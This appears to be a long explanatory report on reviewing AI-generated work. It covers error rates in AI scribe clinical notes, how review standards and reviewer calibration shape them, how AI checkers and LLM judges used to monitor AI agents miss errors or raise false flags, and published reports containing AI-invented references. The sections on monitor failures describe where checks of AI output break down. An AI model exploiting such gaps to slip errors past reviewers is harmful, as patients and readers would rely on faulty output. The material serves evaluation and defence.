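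The higher edit rate might mean the doctors noticed more problems, or only that asking for a change felt easier than typing it. Sharma and colleagues planted no errors, so we can't tell which explanation is right from their experiment. Repeating Biro's simulation with both interfaces would show whether doctors catch more mistakes with one than with the other.

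## AI-written visit notes: how the review standard sets the flag rate

An AI scribe records the consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note, which the doctor reviews and approves. Products differ in whether they keep the recording and transcript, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026). If neither is kept, the doctor may have only their memory of the visit to check the note against, whereas they can check an AI-drafted reply by rereading the patient's message.

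The doctor also has to decide what counts as an error. A missing allergy clearly counts, but doctors may disagree about a symptom under the wrong heading or a date that the patient never gave. The review standard is the rule, written or unwritten, that settles these cases.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and looked for errors in the 565 notes they produced. The consultations were 57 recordings of UK doctors with actors, 45 simulated US visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote, so none involved real patients.

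The AI model Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, usually for one kind of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep, and nobody audited the rest. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked the remaining candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate they could defend rejecting. When they disagreed, a third model decided.

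This process confirmed 618 candidates in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Different searches often found the same error, so the 618 candidates were roughly 265 distinct errors.

Some errors could have harmed a patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead another doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Another note gave the patient's name as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. The scribes had no patient records to take names or dates from, though some would in a real clinic. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a confirmed error falls to 24.8%.

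A physician among the authors checked 21 of the confirmed errors and agreed with 20. A clinician from outside the study checked 12 others and agreed with all of them. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors, so they turned down only one of the 46 items. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may simply have accepted whatever they were shown. Including a few made-up errors would have tested this. The authors also sell evaluation tools, although they have released this method for anyone to rerun.

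### The same candidates under a looser standard

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidates, changing only the instruction. The original, strict instruction was to reject any candidate that was clinically immaterial or normal in medical notes, and to reject when uncertain. The lenient instruction was to confirm anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". A strict reviewer here is hard to persuade that something is an error, and so flags less.

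| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed, of 1,295 | Notes with a confirmed error, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) |
| Both, with a third model deciding splits, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) |

Under the lenient instruction, the same model confirmed every error it had confirmed under the strict one, and more than eight times as many in total. The share confirmed changed most for text under the wrong heading, where the three-model panel had confirmed 4.3% of candidate errors and the lenient review confirmed 88.5%.

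GPT-5.5 also found errors in twice as many notes as the other model when both had the same strict instructions. Two reviewers can therefore apply the same written standard differently.

Changing the standard changes the defect rate as well as the reviewer's threshold for flagging, because a defect is whatever the review is meant to catch. Suppose a doctor corrects 30 of the 115 notes, each for a fault that counts under both standards. Those same 30 corrections cover 94% of the defective notes by the strict panel's count of 32, but 27% by the lenient count of 111.

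The review standard also affects comparisons between products. The share of candidates confirmed was about 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict standard, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, which also reversed the order of the two worst scribes. When a hospital compares two vendors' published error rates, the difference may mostly reflect the vendors' review standards.

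Neither standard gives the true error rate. A clinic that only wants to prevent immediate harm could reasonably ignore misplaced text, but a clinic whose software automatically reads the allergy section could not.

### A vendor's two error rates for one product

Fox and colleagues cite another comparison, in which a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of one product's notes and clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The figures come from a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, that Bergman and colleagues posted on medRxiv on 21 August 2026. All of its authors are affiliated with the vendor whose product they tested.

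The clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes if the automated reviewer was right every time, but if the clinicians were right, about three-quarters of the notes it flagged were sound. Both could easily have been wrong about some notes, and the percentages alone aren't enough to work out how many.

Adding more clinicians might not settle the question. In another August preprint, which shares three of those authors, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

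Part of the disagreement may be about which inferences a note can include. In a preprint from a different vendor, Vachhani and colleagues found that the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported by the conversation. If a review standard doesn't mention inferences, each reviewer has to decide whether to flag them.

Unaided clinicians found few errors in Bergman's study, while clinicians in Fox's study confirmed nearly every error that someone pointed out to them. The studies used different notes and clinicians, so the comparison is only suggestive. But searching for an error and judging one are different tasks, so a doctor may have a sensible standard and still miss errors that it covers.

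### Why omissions are hard to flag

O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are especially hard to identify because no sentence in the note prompts the doctor to question them. A doctor who reads an invented symptom can ask whether the patient mentioned it. To catch an omission, the doctor has to recall the conversation, notice what is missing and decide whether it belonged in the note.

Reviewers can differ widely on that last decision. Fox's panel confirmed 24.6% of the candidates for invented content but only 6.1% of the candidates for omissions. The researchers had an AI model classify 40 of the rejected omissions:

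| Reason for rejection | Number of 40 |
|---|---|
| The fact wasn't important enough | 17 |
| The fact was elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| This kind of note didn't need the fact | 9 |
| The panel was wrong to reject it | 3 |
| Nobody had said it in the consultation | 1 |

The second row may matter in practice, because a doctor who reads only the medication list won't see a drug that appears only in the patient's history. One reviewer would call that an omission and another would call it misplaced text. Fox's panel usually counted the drug as recorded.

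Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox's panel confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier studies with human reviewers. The scribes and consultations also differed, but a panel that rejects most omissions will report a low share of them. Omissions remain common in newer systems. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues that found omissions in 25 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries and invented content in only two.

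### One invented splint and six omissions

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors handled both kinds of error. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, took an hour's break, then wrote them again by editing AI drafts. The AI worked from the patients' records rather than from a recording.

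An audit of the 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. With only six physicians, the true catch rate for that error could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Other invented details might be much harder to spot.

The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues didn't report how often the physicians restored the missing facts when editing. They found that physicians' notes written without AI left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases (58%), and took this as a sign that the missing facts weren't critical to safety.

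That may be correct, but the developers had trained the model on the hospital's own discharge cases to write notes like its physicians'. If those physicians habitually leave out something useful, the model could learn to leave it out too, and the physicians would be unlikely to notice because the draft would look complete to them.

### 356 assessments from 7,545 notes

During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the assessed notes and invented content in 11.5%. In 19 notes (5.3%), the physician rated an error 4 or 5 on a 0-to-5 scale of potential harm.

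If the same share applied to all 7,545 notes, about 400 would have contained an error that serious. But the 356 notes were not a random sample. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and each was supposed to assess ten notes a day for two days. Most assessed fewer, with a median of 11. Busy physicians may have skipped the long, complicated visits where errors are more likely, so the true rate could be higher. Others may have been more likely to report a bad note than a good one, so it could also be lower.

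More assessments from the same willing physicians wouldn't solve this problem. The software could instead choose notes at random, and the hospital could follow up on missing assessments or at least compare the visits that lack them with the rest.

The physicians were also assessing notes of their own visits by their own standards. The survey asked whether the draft left out anything they would have included, so a fact they would also have left out, like many of those in Seoul, would not count as an omission. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians similarly audited their own notes and rated 82.5% of them favourably for thoroughness. UW Medicine (2026) reports that AI scribes did especially poorly on thoroughness when the Veterans Health Administration compared their notes with human-written ones. The products and cases differed, but raters who didn't conduct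 the visit may also expect different things from a note.

Edit rates in the California pilot varied even more, from an average of 1.9% of words changed for one physician to 69.3% for another. Of the 960 notes with individual editing data, 14.9% had no edits. That doesn't necessarily mean the review was careless, since physicians reported no fault in 68% of the notes they assessed.

### Writing a standard that reviewers can share

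Calibration means getting reviewers to apply the same standard. It starts with a written rule that has severity levels and examples. The table lists Fox's three levels, each with examples from the two studies and a decision a clinic might make.

| Level | Definition | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could plausibly change treatment or safety | The note records a heart tracing as done when the clinic has yet to arrange it | Flag |
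| Supporting | Makes the record worse without changing what happens next | "Last December" becomes December 2025, a year the patient never gave | Flag |
| Peripheral | Has no plausible consequence | The note mentions that the patient can use a computer | Pass |

Definitions alone leave too much room for interpretation. Physicians in the California pilot rated a false statement that a patient was taking methadone a 3, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes a 4. Both ratings may have been sensible for those patients, but another physician could easily have reversed them. Taylor and colleagues say their scale would need local calibration.

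The most useful examples are pairs of similar cases that the standard classifies differently. Leaving out a vitamin supplement may be peripheral for most patients but critical if the supplement is vitamin K and the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner that vitamin K counteracts. The standard should also say whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing, and which inferences a note may include.

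Reviewers then score the same set of notes, using the transcripts and without seeing one another's answers. The set should include both sound and faulty notes, so that someone who flags everything doesn't get a perfect score. In Fox's study, the two clinicians saw different items, which let them check more errors but made it impossible to measure how well they agreed.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. When most items pass, this share can be high even if the reviewers are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

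**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The real example below uses Fox's two AI reviewers, with the numbers of one-sided confirmations calculated from each model's overall confirmation rate.

| | GPT-5.5 confirmed | GPT-5.5 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5 confirmed** | 423 | 132 | 555 |
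| **Claude Opus 5 rejected** | 680 | 4,663 | 5,343 |
| **Total** | 1,103 | 4,795 | 5,898 |

Both models confirmed 423 candidates and both rejected 4,663, so they agreed on 5,086, or 86.2%. Claude Opus 5 confirmed 9.4% of candidates and GPT-5.5 confirmed 18.7%. If each had confirmed candidates at random at those rates, both would have confirmed 0.094 × 0.187 = 1.8% and both would have rejected 0.906 × 0.813 = 73.7%. Chance agreement is therefore about 75.4%, and kappa is (0.862 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) = 0.44, which Fox and colleagues describe as moderate.

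Kappa is of little use when reviewers flag almost nothing. If one reviewer flags none of 100 notes and another flags two, they agree on 98%, but chance agreement is also 98%, so kappa is 0. If neither flags anything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A calibration set therefore needs far more faulty notes than ordinary work contains.

The sample also needs to be reasonably large. When Fox's physician graded the severity of 20 items, the grades matched those of the AI models on 14, and no difference exceeded one level. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.63, with a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.86. Twenty items are enough to start a useful discussion, but too few to show that one pair of reviewers agrees better than another.

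An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on omissions if the reviewers agree on everything else. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* advises reporting correctness, completeness and safety separately, and it would help to report agreement scores separately for each as well.

### Settling disagreements

After scoring, the reviewers explain their verdicts on the notes where they disagreed, and someone with authority over the standard adjudicates each case. The adjudicator can first ask whether both reviewers noticed the fault. If one overlooked it, the standard may be fine and that reviewer may need more time or practice. If both saw it but only one thought it worth flagging, the standard needs a clearer rule, and the case can become one of its examples.

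The reviewers should then score a new set of notes, because a higher kappa on the old set might show only that they remember the discussion.

### When reviewers agree and are both wrong

Suppose 10 of 100 notes contain a wrong dose and another 10 leave out an allergy. Two reviewers both flag all the wrong doses and none of the missing allergies. They agree on every note, so their kappa is 1, but they have caught only half of the errors. Adjudication wouldn't help because there is no disagreement to resolve.

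Something similar may have happened with Fox's AI reviewers. The outside clinician reviewed four of the candidates that both models had rejected and judged all four to be genuine, critical errors. In one, the doctor had explained which kind of rash can signal meningitis, and the note recorded that rash as if the patient had it. There were only four items, two of them came from the same conversation, and this clinician accepted everything in the set. Still, the models' agreement clearly didn't prove that they were right.

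Calibration can lower the catch rate. If a senior doctor routinely overlooks missing allergies and trains the other reviewers to match their verdicts, kappa will rise because the reviewers agree more often, but they will catch fewer of these omissions.

The calibration set therefore needs an answer key that doesn't depend on the reviewers' verdicts. The clinic can make one by removing a known fact from a copy of a good note, or by having someone list the important facts in the transcript before seeing the note, then check whether the note includes each one. It can then report each reviewer's catch rate alongside kappa, with a separate figure for omissions.

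### When to calibrate again

A new version of the scribe may make different mistakes, so reviewers should repeat the exercise when the model changes. Fox and colleagues could not find a version number for any of the three products. The clinic may therefore not know when the model changes, so it is also sensible to repeat the exercise on a fixed schedule.

Reviewers should also recalibrate when the standard changes. An earlier version of Fox's panel confirmed 37.3% of its candidates, compared with 10.5% for the final version. The models, notes and search method had also changed, so the researchers couldn't say how much each change contributed to the difference.

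A clinic can avoid that uncertainty by having its reviewers score the same stored notes under both the old and new standards, with half the reviewers starting with each. If they flag 40 notes under the old standard and 15 under the new one, the clinic should expect fewer flags in ordinary work too, and it will need a new baseline for its drift chart from the day the standard changes.

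## Reviewers who use AI to check AI

Fox and colleagues used AI models to search clinical notes for errors, then asked clinicians to confirm some of them. In a review gate, an AI checker can similarly give the reviewer an opinion on each draft. The checker may find errors the reviewer would have missed, but the reviewer may also accept the checker's opinion when it is wrong.

### AI help that hid a loss

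*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects. The researchers recruited 416 people online to judge 3,957 items on which AI models often make mistakes. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it as unsafe, some asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and others were factual questions. Three people answered each item without help, three with one form of AI help and three with another, giving 35,613 judgements. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

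One form of help used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to split the item into smaller questions, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy barely moved, but it combines items that the model answered correctly on its own with items that it got wrong.

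| Committee accuracy | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, items sorted by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's list of answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, items sorted by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

The first column can be calculated from other figures in the paper. Of every 1,000 items, Sonnet answered 653 correctly and 347 wrongly. With its list on screen, committees gained about 48 correct answers among the 653 and lost about 56 among the 347, so the total fell by only 8. With Gemini's smaller questions, they gained about 73 and lost about 53, so the total rose by 20.

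A review gate exists to catch the model's mistakes, and people corrected far fewer of them. This loss would be even harder to see with an AI system that is usually right. If Sonnet were right on 98% of items and people responded as they did here, their overall accuracy would rise from about 75% to 82%, but the share of Sonnet's errors they corrected would still fall from 37% to 21%.

Judging the robot plans is the task closest to the work of a review gate. Without help, committees refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. They refused 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. With help, they also wrongly refused fewer safe plans. Both changes lower the flag rate, so a manager who saw fewer refusals and fewer complaints about needless ones could easily conclude that the AI help was working.

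Sonnet's list often included the right answer. For deceptive messages, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't following its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or people may have found the same mistake tempting.

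In one item, an assistant answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then said in a second message that it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without help called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's list described it as truthful and offered the opposite reading as an alternative. Two of the three people who saw the list chose "not deceptive".

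### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They ran the three conditions as separate online studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Only 11 people judged robot plans without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions, so a few unusually careful people could have raised the unassisted figure.

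The main results are for committees of three, whereas many review gates have one reviewer per item. But individuals showed the same pattern. On items the model got wrong, their accuracy averaged 12.6 points lower with the list and 10.8 points lower with the smaller questions across the eight sets of items.

The study also sorted items by an answer the model gave separately, which didn't always match the help people saw. On two of the eight sets, the model could search the web for its separate answer but not when helping people. The raters were online workers paid $15 for about an hour, and specialists might rely less on the AI in their own field. Still, wrong suggestions greatly reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier.

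### Noticing a fault without flagging it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its reasons, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The study therefore recorded doubts about the AI separately from changes to the experts' own scores.

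The researchers had planted errors in some of the AI scores, changing each by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were clear enough to use in the analysis. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

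The experts revised their own scores in 21% of cases after a planted error and 17% after a sound AI score. The low rate after planted errors does not by itself show poor review, because an expert whose own score was sensible should keep it when the AI's score is wrong.

At many review gates, however, the AI's draft goes out unless the reviewer stops it, so an expert who doubts the draft but does nothing releases the error. Noticing a fault produces a flag only if the reviewer acts on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference. The eye doctor who disagreed with a draft's advice on hair washing but didn't remove it took only the first of these steps.

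A review gate could record doubts by asking reviewers for an agreement rating with every decision and sending low-rated drafts to a second reviewer. At EduPanel's rates, if 2% of drafts were defective, reviewers would give low ratings to 88 of the 200 defective drafts in every 10,000, and to 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only about one in 12 of the drafts sent to the second reviewer would contain an error. In practice, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the defective drafts, because more than a fifth of the scores that the experts saw were planted errors.

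The AI's comments had some value. On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. In one biology video, the AI spotted a mistake about when DNA replicates that all 12 experts had missed. But no group rescored the videos without the AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller, 0.05 to 0.10 points, when measured against four reference scores based only on the experts' blind ratings.

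### When an AI checker rejects sound work

An AI checker can also decide alone which drafts a person sees. The system that wrote the draft may supply a record of its work. One might expect a long, confident record to make the checker less careful, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem.

Researchers had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as price and good service. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and if it broke one, a customer review on the page always revealed the fault. The researchers varied the record of work that came with the recommendation, from none to a step-by-step account with a claim that the requirements had been verified.

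Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught nearly all the errors whatever the record contained. But where the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39% with no record to 60% with the most detailed records. That share rose from 58% to 96% for a model from Alibaba, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

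About 60% of the reasons for these false flags were that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated that reason and reduced false flags in all five models. But in the three most affected models, false flags still increased as the record became more detailed.

The models caught almost no additional errors, although the higher flag rate would look like stricter checking. In 10,000 drafts, 200 of them defective, false flags at these rates would rise from about 3,800 to 5,900. A person reviewing the flagged drafts would find an error in about one in 30 instead of one in 20.

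The evidence of each error was always visible, so the experiment can't show whether a polished record helps conceal a subtle fault. Chen and colleagues also did not test people, who may respond differently to the same records.

Original evidence seems more useful to a checker than the AI system's own account of its work. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors, such as a dose ten times too high, in 416 simulated runs of AI agents working with patient records. Six AI models judged the faulty runs and their correct originals. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones and flagged 56% of the correct runs.

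When the models also saw the agent's actions and the data it had received from the patient records, they flagged only 7% of correct runs and could usually tell faulty runs from correct ones. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the results overall, and it made misreported clinical values harder to detect.

Like people, the models sometimes detected a problem but still judged the content safe. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine with explanations that mentioned a contradiction between a reported value and the patient's record.

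Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest model's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were faulty. At the 1% rate, a reviewer who dismisses most of the warnings may therefore be doing the job well.

### What several checkers still miss

Using several different AI checkers can catch more errors than using one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all the systems combined caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

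All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting every measure and exclusion. This left no wrong sentence on the page, as when an AI-drafted note leaves out an allergy. But without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them.

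A fixed rule can catch an omission if someone knows in advance what should be there. In Ghafouri's tests, a rule-based checker caught all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test. Across all the planted errors, the checker caught only 71%, a majority vote of the AI models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. A journal could require a statement about unreported measures and reject any submission without one.

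Litvak didn't measure false flags. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems he lists made 3,641 in total. Many comments probably overlap, and some may identify real faults already in the papers, but someone would have to read them to find out. Litvak also acknowledges that he didn't check every planted error by hand. An AI model matched the comments to the errors, and he checked only a few of its decisions.

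### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

Suppose an AI checker catches 70% of errors and a reviewer working alone catches 50%. If they miss errors independently and a flag from either one stops the release, together they catch 85% of errors (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). If the reviewer accepts everything the checker passes, they catch at most 70%. In practice, people and AI systems tend to miss some of the same errors, as the testers and Anthropic's command classifier did.

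People may still add more than a second AI model would. In Shi and colleagues' data, the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with unassisted people's errors. Sonnet alone was 65.3% accurate, and taking the right answer whenever either Sonnet or an unassisted committee gave it would have raised that to 78.0%. But in a real review, nobody knows in advance which one is right. The researchers tried many automatic ways of choosing between the two, and on average these did slightly worse than always using the better one.

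Asking reviewers to overrule the AI more often is unlikely to help much. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, about two-thirds of all overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. More detailed displays of the advice didn't help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

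Explanations are also an unreliable remedy. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. It also cites evidence that prompting people to think before accepting advice can reduce over-reliance, although users rate systems that do this less favourably.

One such prompt is to ask for a first verdict before showing the AI's view. *First Impressions* (2026) offers some support from online shopping. AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they appeared before the reviews, and often didn't change people's opinions when they had read the reviews first. However, these people were forming opinions of products, not looking for errors.

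Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's could also make reviewers too stubborn. According to research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice far from their initial judgement, though clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. A reviewer who has already passed a draft might therefore dismiss a correct warning. EduPanel's experts gave a first verdict and still caught fewer than half of the planted errors, but Dong and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

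Reviewers' verdicts before they see the AI's advice are useful as a measurement, even if giving them doesn't improve decisions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the standard research design, in which people give a verdict, see the AI's advice and then give a final verdict. A review gate could record the same three steps.

| First verdict | AI checker | Final verdict | What the record shows |
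|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Flag | Flag | The reviewer changed the verdict to match the checker |
| Pass | Flag | Pass | The reviewer rejected the checker's warning |
| Flag | Pass | Pass | The reviewer withdrew a flag after the checker disagreed |
| Flag | Pass | Flag | The reviewer kept the flag despite the checker |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Nothing about whether the reviewer relied on the checker |

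At many gates, most drafts will fall in the last row. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. The other rows don't show who was right. But if the draft contains a planted error, the third row means that the reviewer caught it and then withdrew the flag because of the AI's opinion.

When AI writes the draft, reviewers have to see its work before they can judge it. They could list what a good reply must contain before opening the draft, which might help them notice omissions. None of these studies tested that, and making the list would take up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

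Another option is to show reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. They suggest further study of this approach and of first verdicts, but tested neither. The choice of evidence can also steer people. In one of their examples, Gemini split a comparison of two chatbot replies into smaller questions, and the filled-in answers favoured the wrong reply. All three people who had this help chose the wrong reply, while all three without help chose the right one.

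An organisation can test any of these methods on its own reviewers by hiding the AI's view for a random share of drafts and planting similar errors in both groups. If seeing the AI's view reduced the catch rate from 37% to 21%, as Sonnet's list appeared to do, about 120 planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

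## Published reports with invented references: learning from errors found after release

An organisation that never tests its reviewers may first learn from a reader about an error they missed. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte and the Chicago Sun-Times learned this way that they had published AI-generated references to books that do not exist. Anyone can catch this kind of error by looking up the title.

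### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited invented academic works. It also included a quotation, attributed to a judge, that does not appear in the court's orders.

In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte trains its staff to check AI output against the original sources. According to the letter, staff reviewed this output and corrected some errors, but not all. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".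 Both statements could be true if someone read the citations without looking up the sources. Neither statement gives the number of errors that staff corrected, so outsiders can't estimate what share they caught.

The department also checked a draft. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte 12 "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers, according to emails released under freedom-of-information law (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The invented books and articles had no links in the released report, so an official who only clicked on links would not have noticed them. A manager who saw 12 flags might still have thought the references had been checked carefully.

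The department may also have had no reason to suspect invented sources. Deputy secretary Rishniw (2025) wrote to Deloitte that the department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. She added that Deloitte had not told the department that AI caused the citation errors, although Deloitte claimed in its letter to the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the Associated Press (2025) that he found up to 20 errors in the report. He spotted the first because it credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The Australian Financial Review asked the department about four of the cited works on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

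Deloitte replied that day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the newspaper asked about the judge's quotation, and Deloitte eventually had to correct the summary of that court case too.

After the first enquiry, the department checked the references one by one and marked 46 of the final report's 140 entries as needing review. Many of the faults were minor, such as a missing co-author or an outdated web page, but for 22 entries the checker could not find the cited source. Six of those 22 cited the same invented book.

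Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a new review, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected report on 3 October with its recommendations unchanged. Deloitte agreed to repay the final A$97,587 instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, so the new review seems to have missed some errors.

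Australia's Department of Finance has since changed its contract templates. Suppliers may use only approved AI systems, and must check the output and keep detailed records of their use. These rules are sensible, but an agency would also need to know what the checkers found and what they missed to judge whether the checks work.

### A reading list that the newspaper did not review

On 18 May 2025, the Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Only five were real, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. The rest were invented titles credited to real authors, such as *Tidewater*, a supposed novel by Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same list.

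The supplement came from King Features, a company that sells content to newspapers. Fortune (2025) reports that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI and not double-checking what it produced. Nobody at the newspaper checked the supplement either. Willison (2025) quotes a spokesman for the paper's owner, who said that the company historically had not reviewed these supplements, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher. The newspaper had assumed that its supplier was checking them.

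The news site 404 Media reported the invented titles within days in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025). King Features fired Buscaglia. The newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions and began looking for other false material in it, according to the Associated Press's *Fictional fiction*. The chief executive of the Sun-Times' owner said it was unacceptable that readers hadn't been told the supplement came from outside the newsroom.

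Content that nobody reviews produces no flags. If an organisation counts that content as passed, its flag rate falls and its reviewers appear to have approved work they never saw. The organisation should separately report the share of items that received no review.

### Further cases in 2026

Similar errors have continued to appear. In May 2026, EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes after GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found invented data and a citation of a nonexistent McKinsey report, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. In June, KPMG withdrew a study of AI agents about eight months after publishing it. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that organisations including UBS and the UK's National Health Service had disputed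 the study's claims about their use of AI.

South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes that case and an earlier one at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Document | Who counted the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA threat report, 2025 | Researchers at a German public institution | 26 of 492 footnotes incorrect (5%) |
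| South Africa's draft AI policy, 2026 | Article One, a civil rights group | At least 6 of 67 sources invented (9%) |
| Deloitte's Australian report, 2025 | The department that commissioned it | 46 of 140 entries marked for review (33%) |
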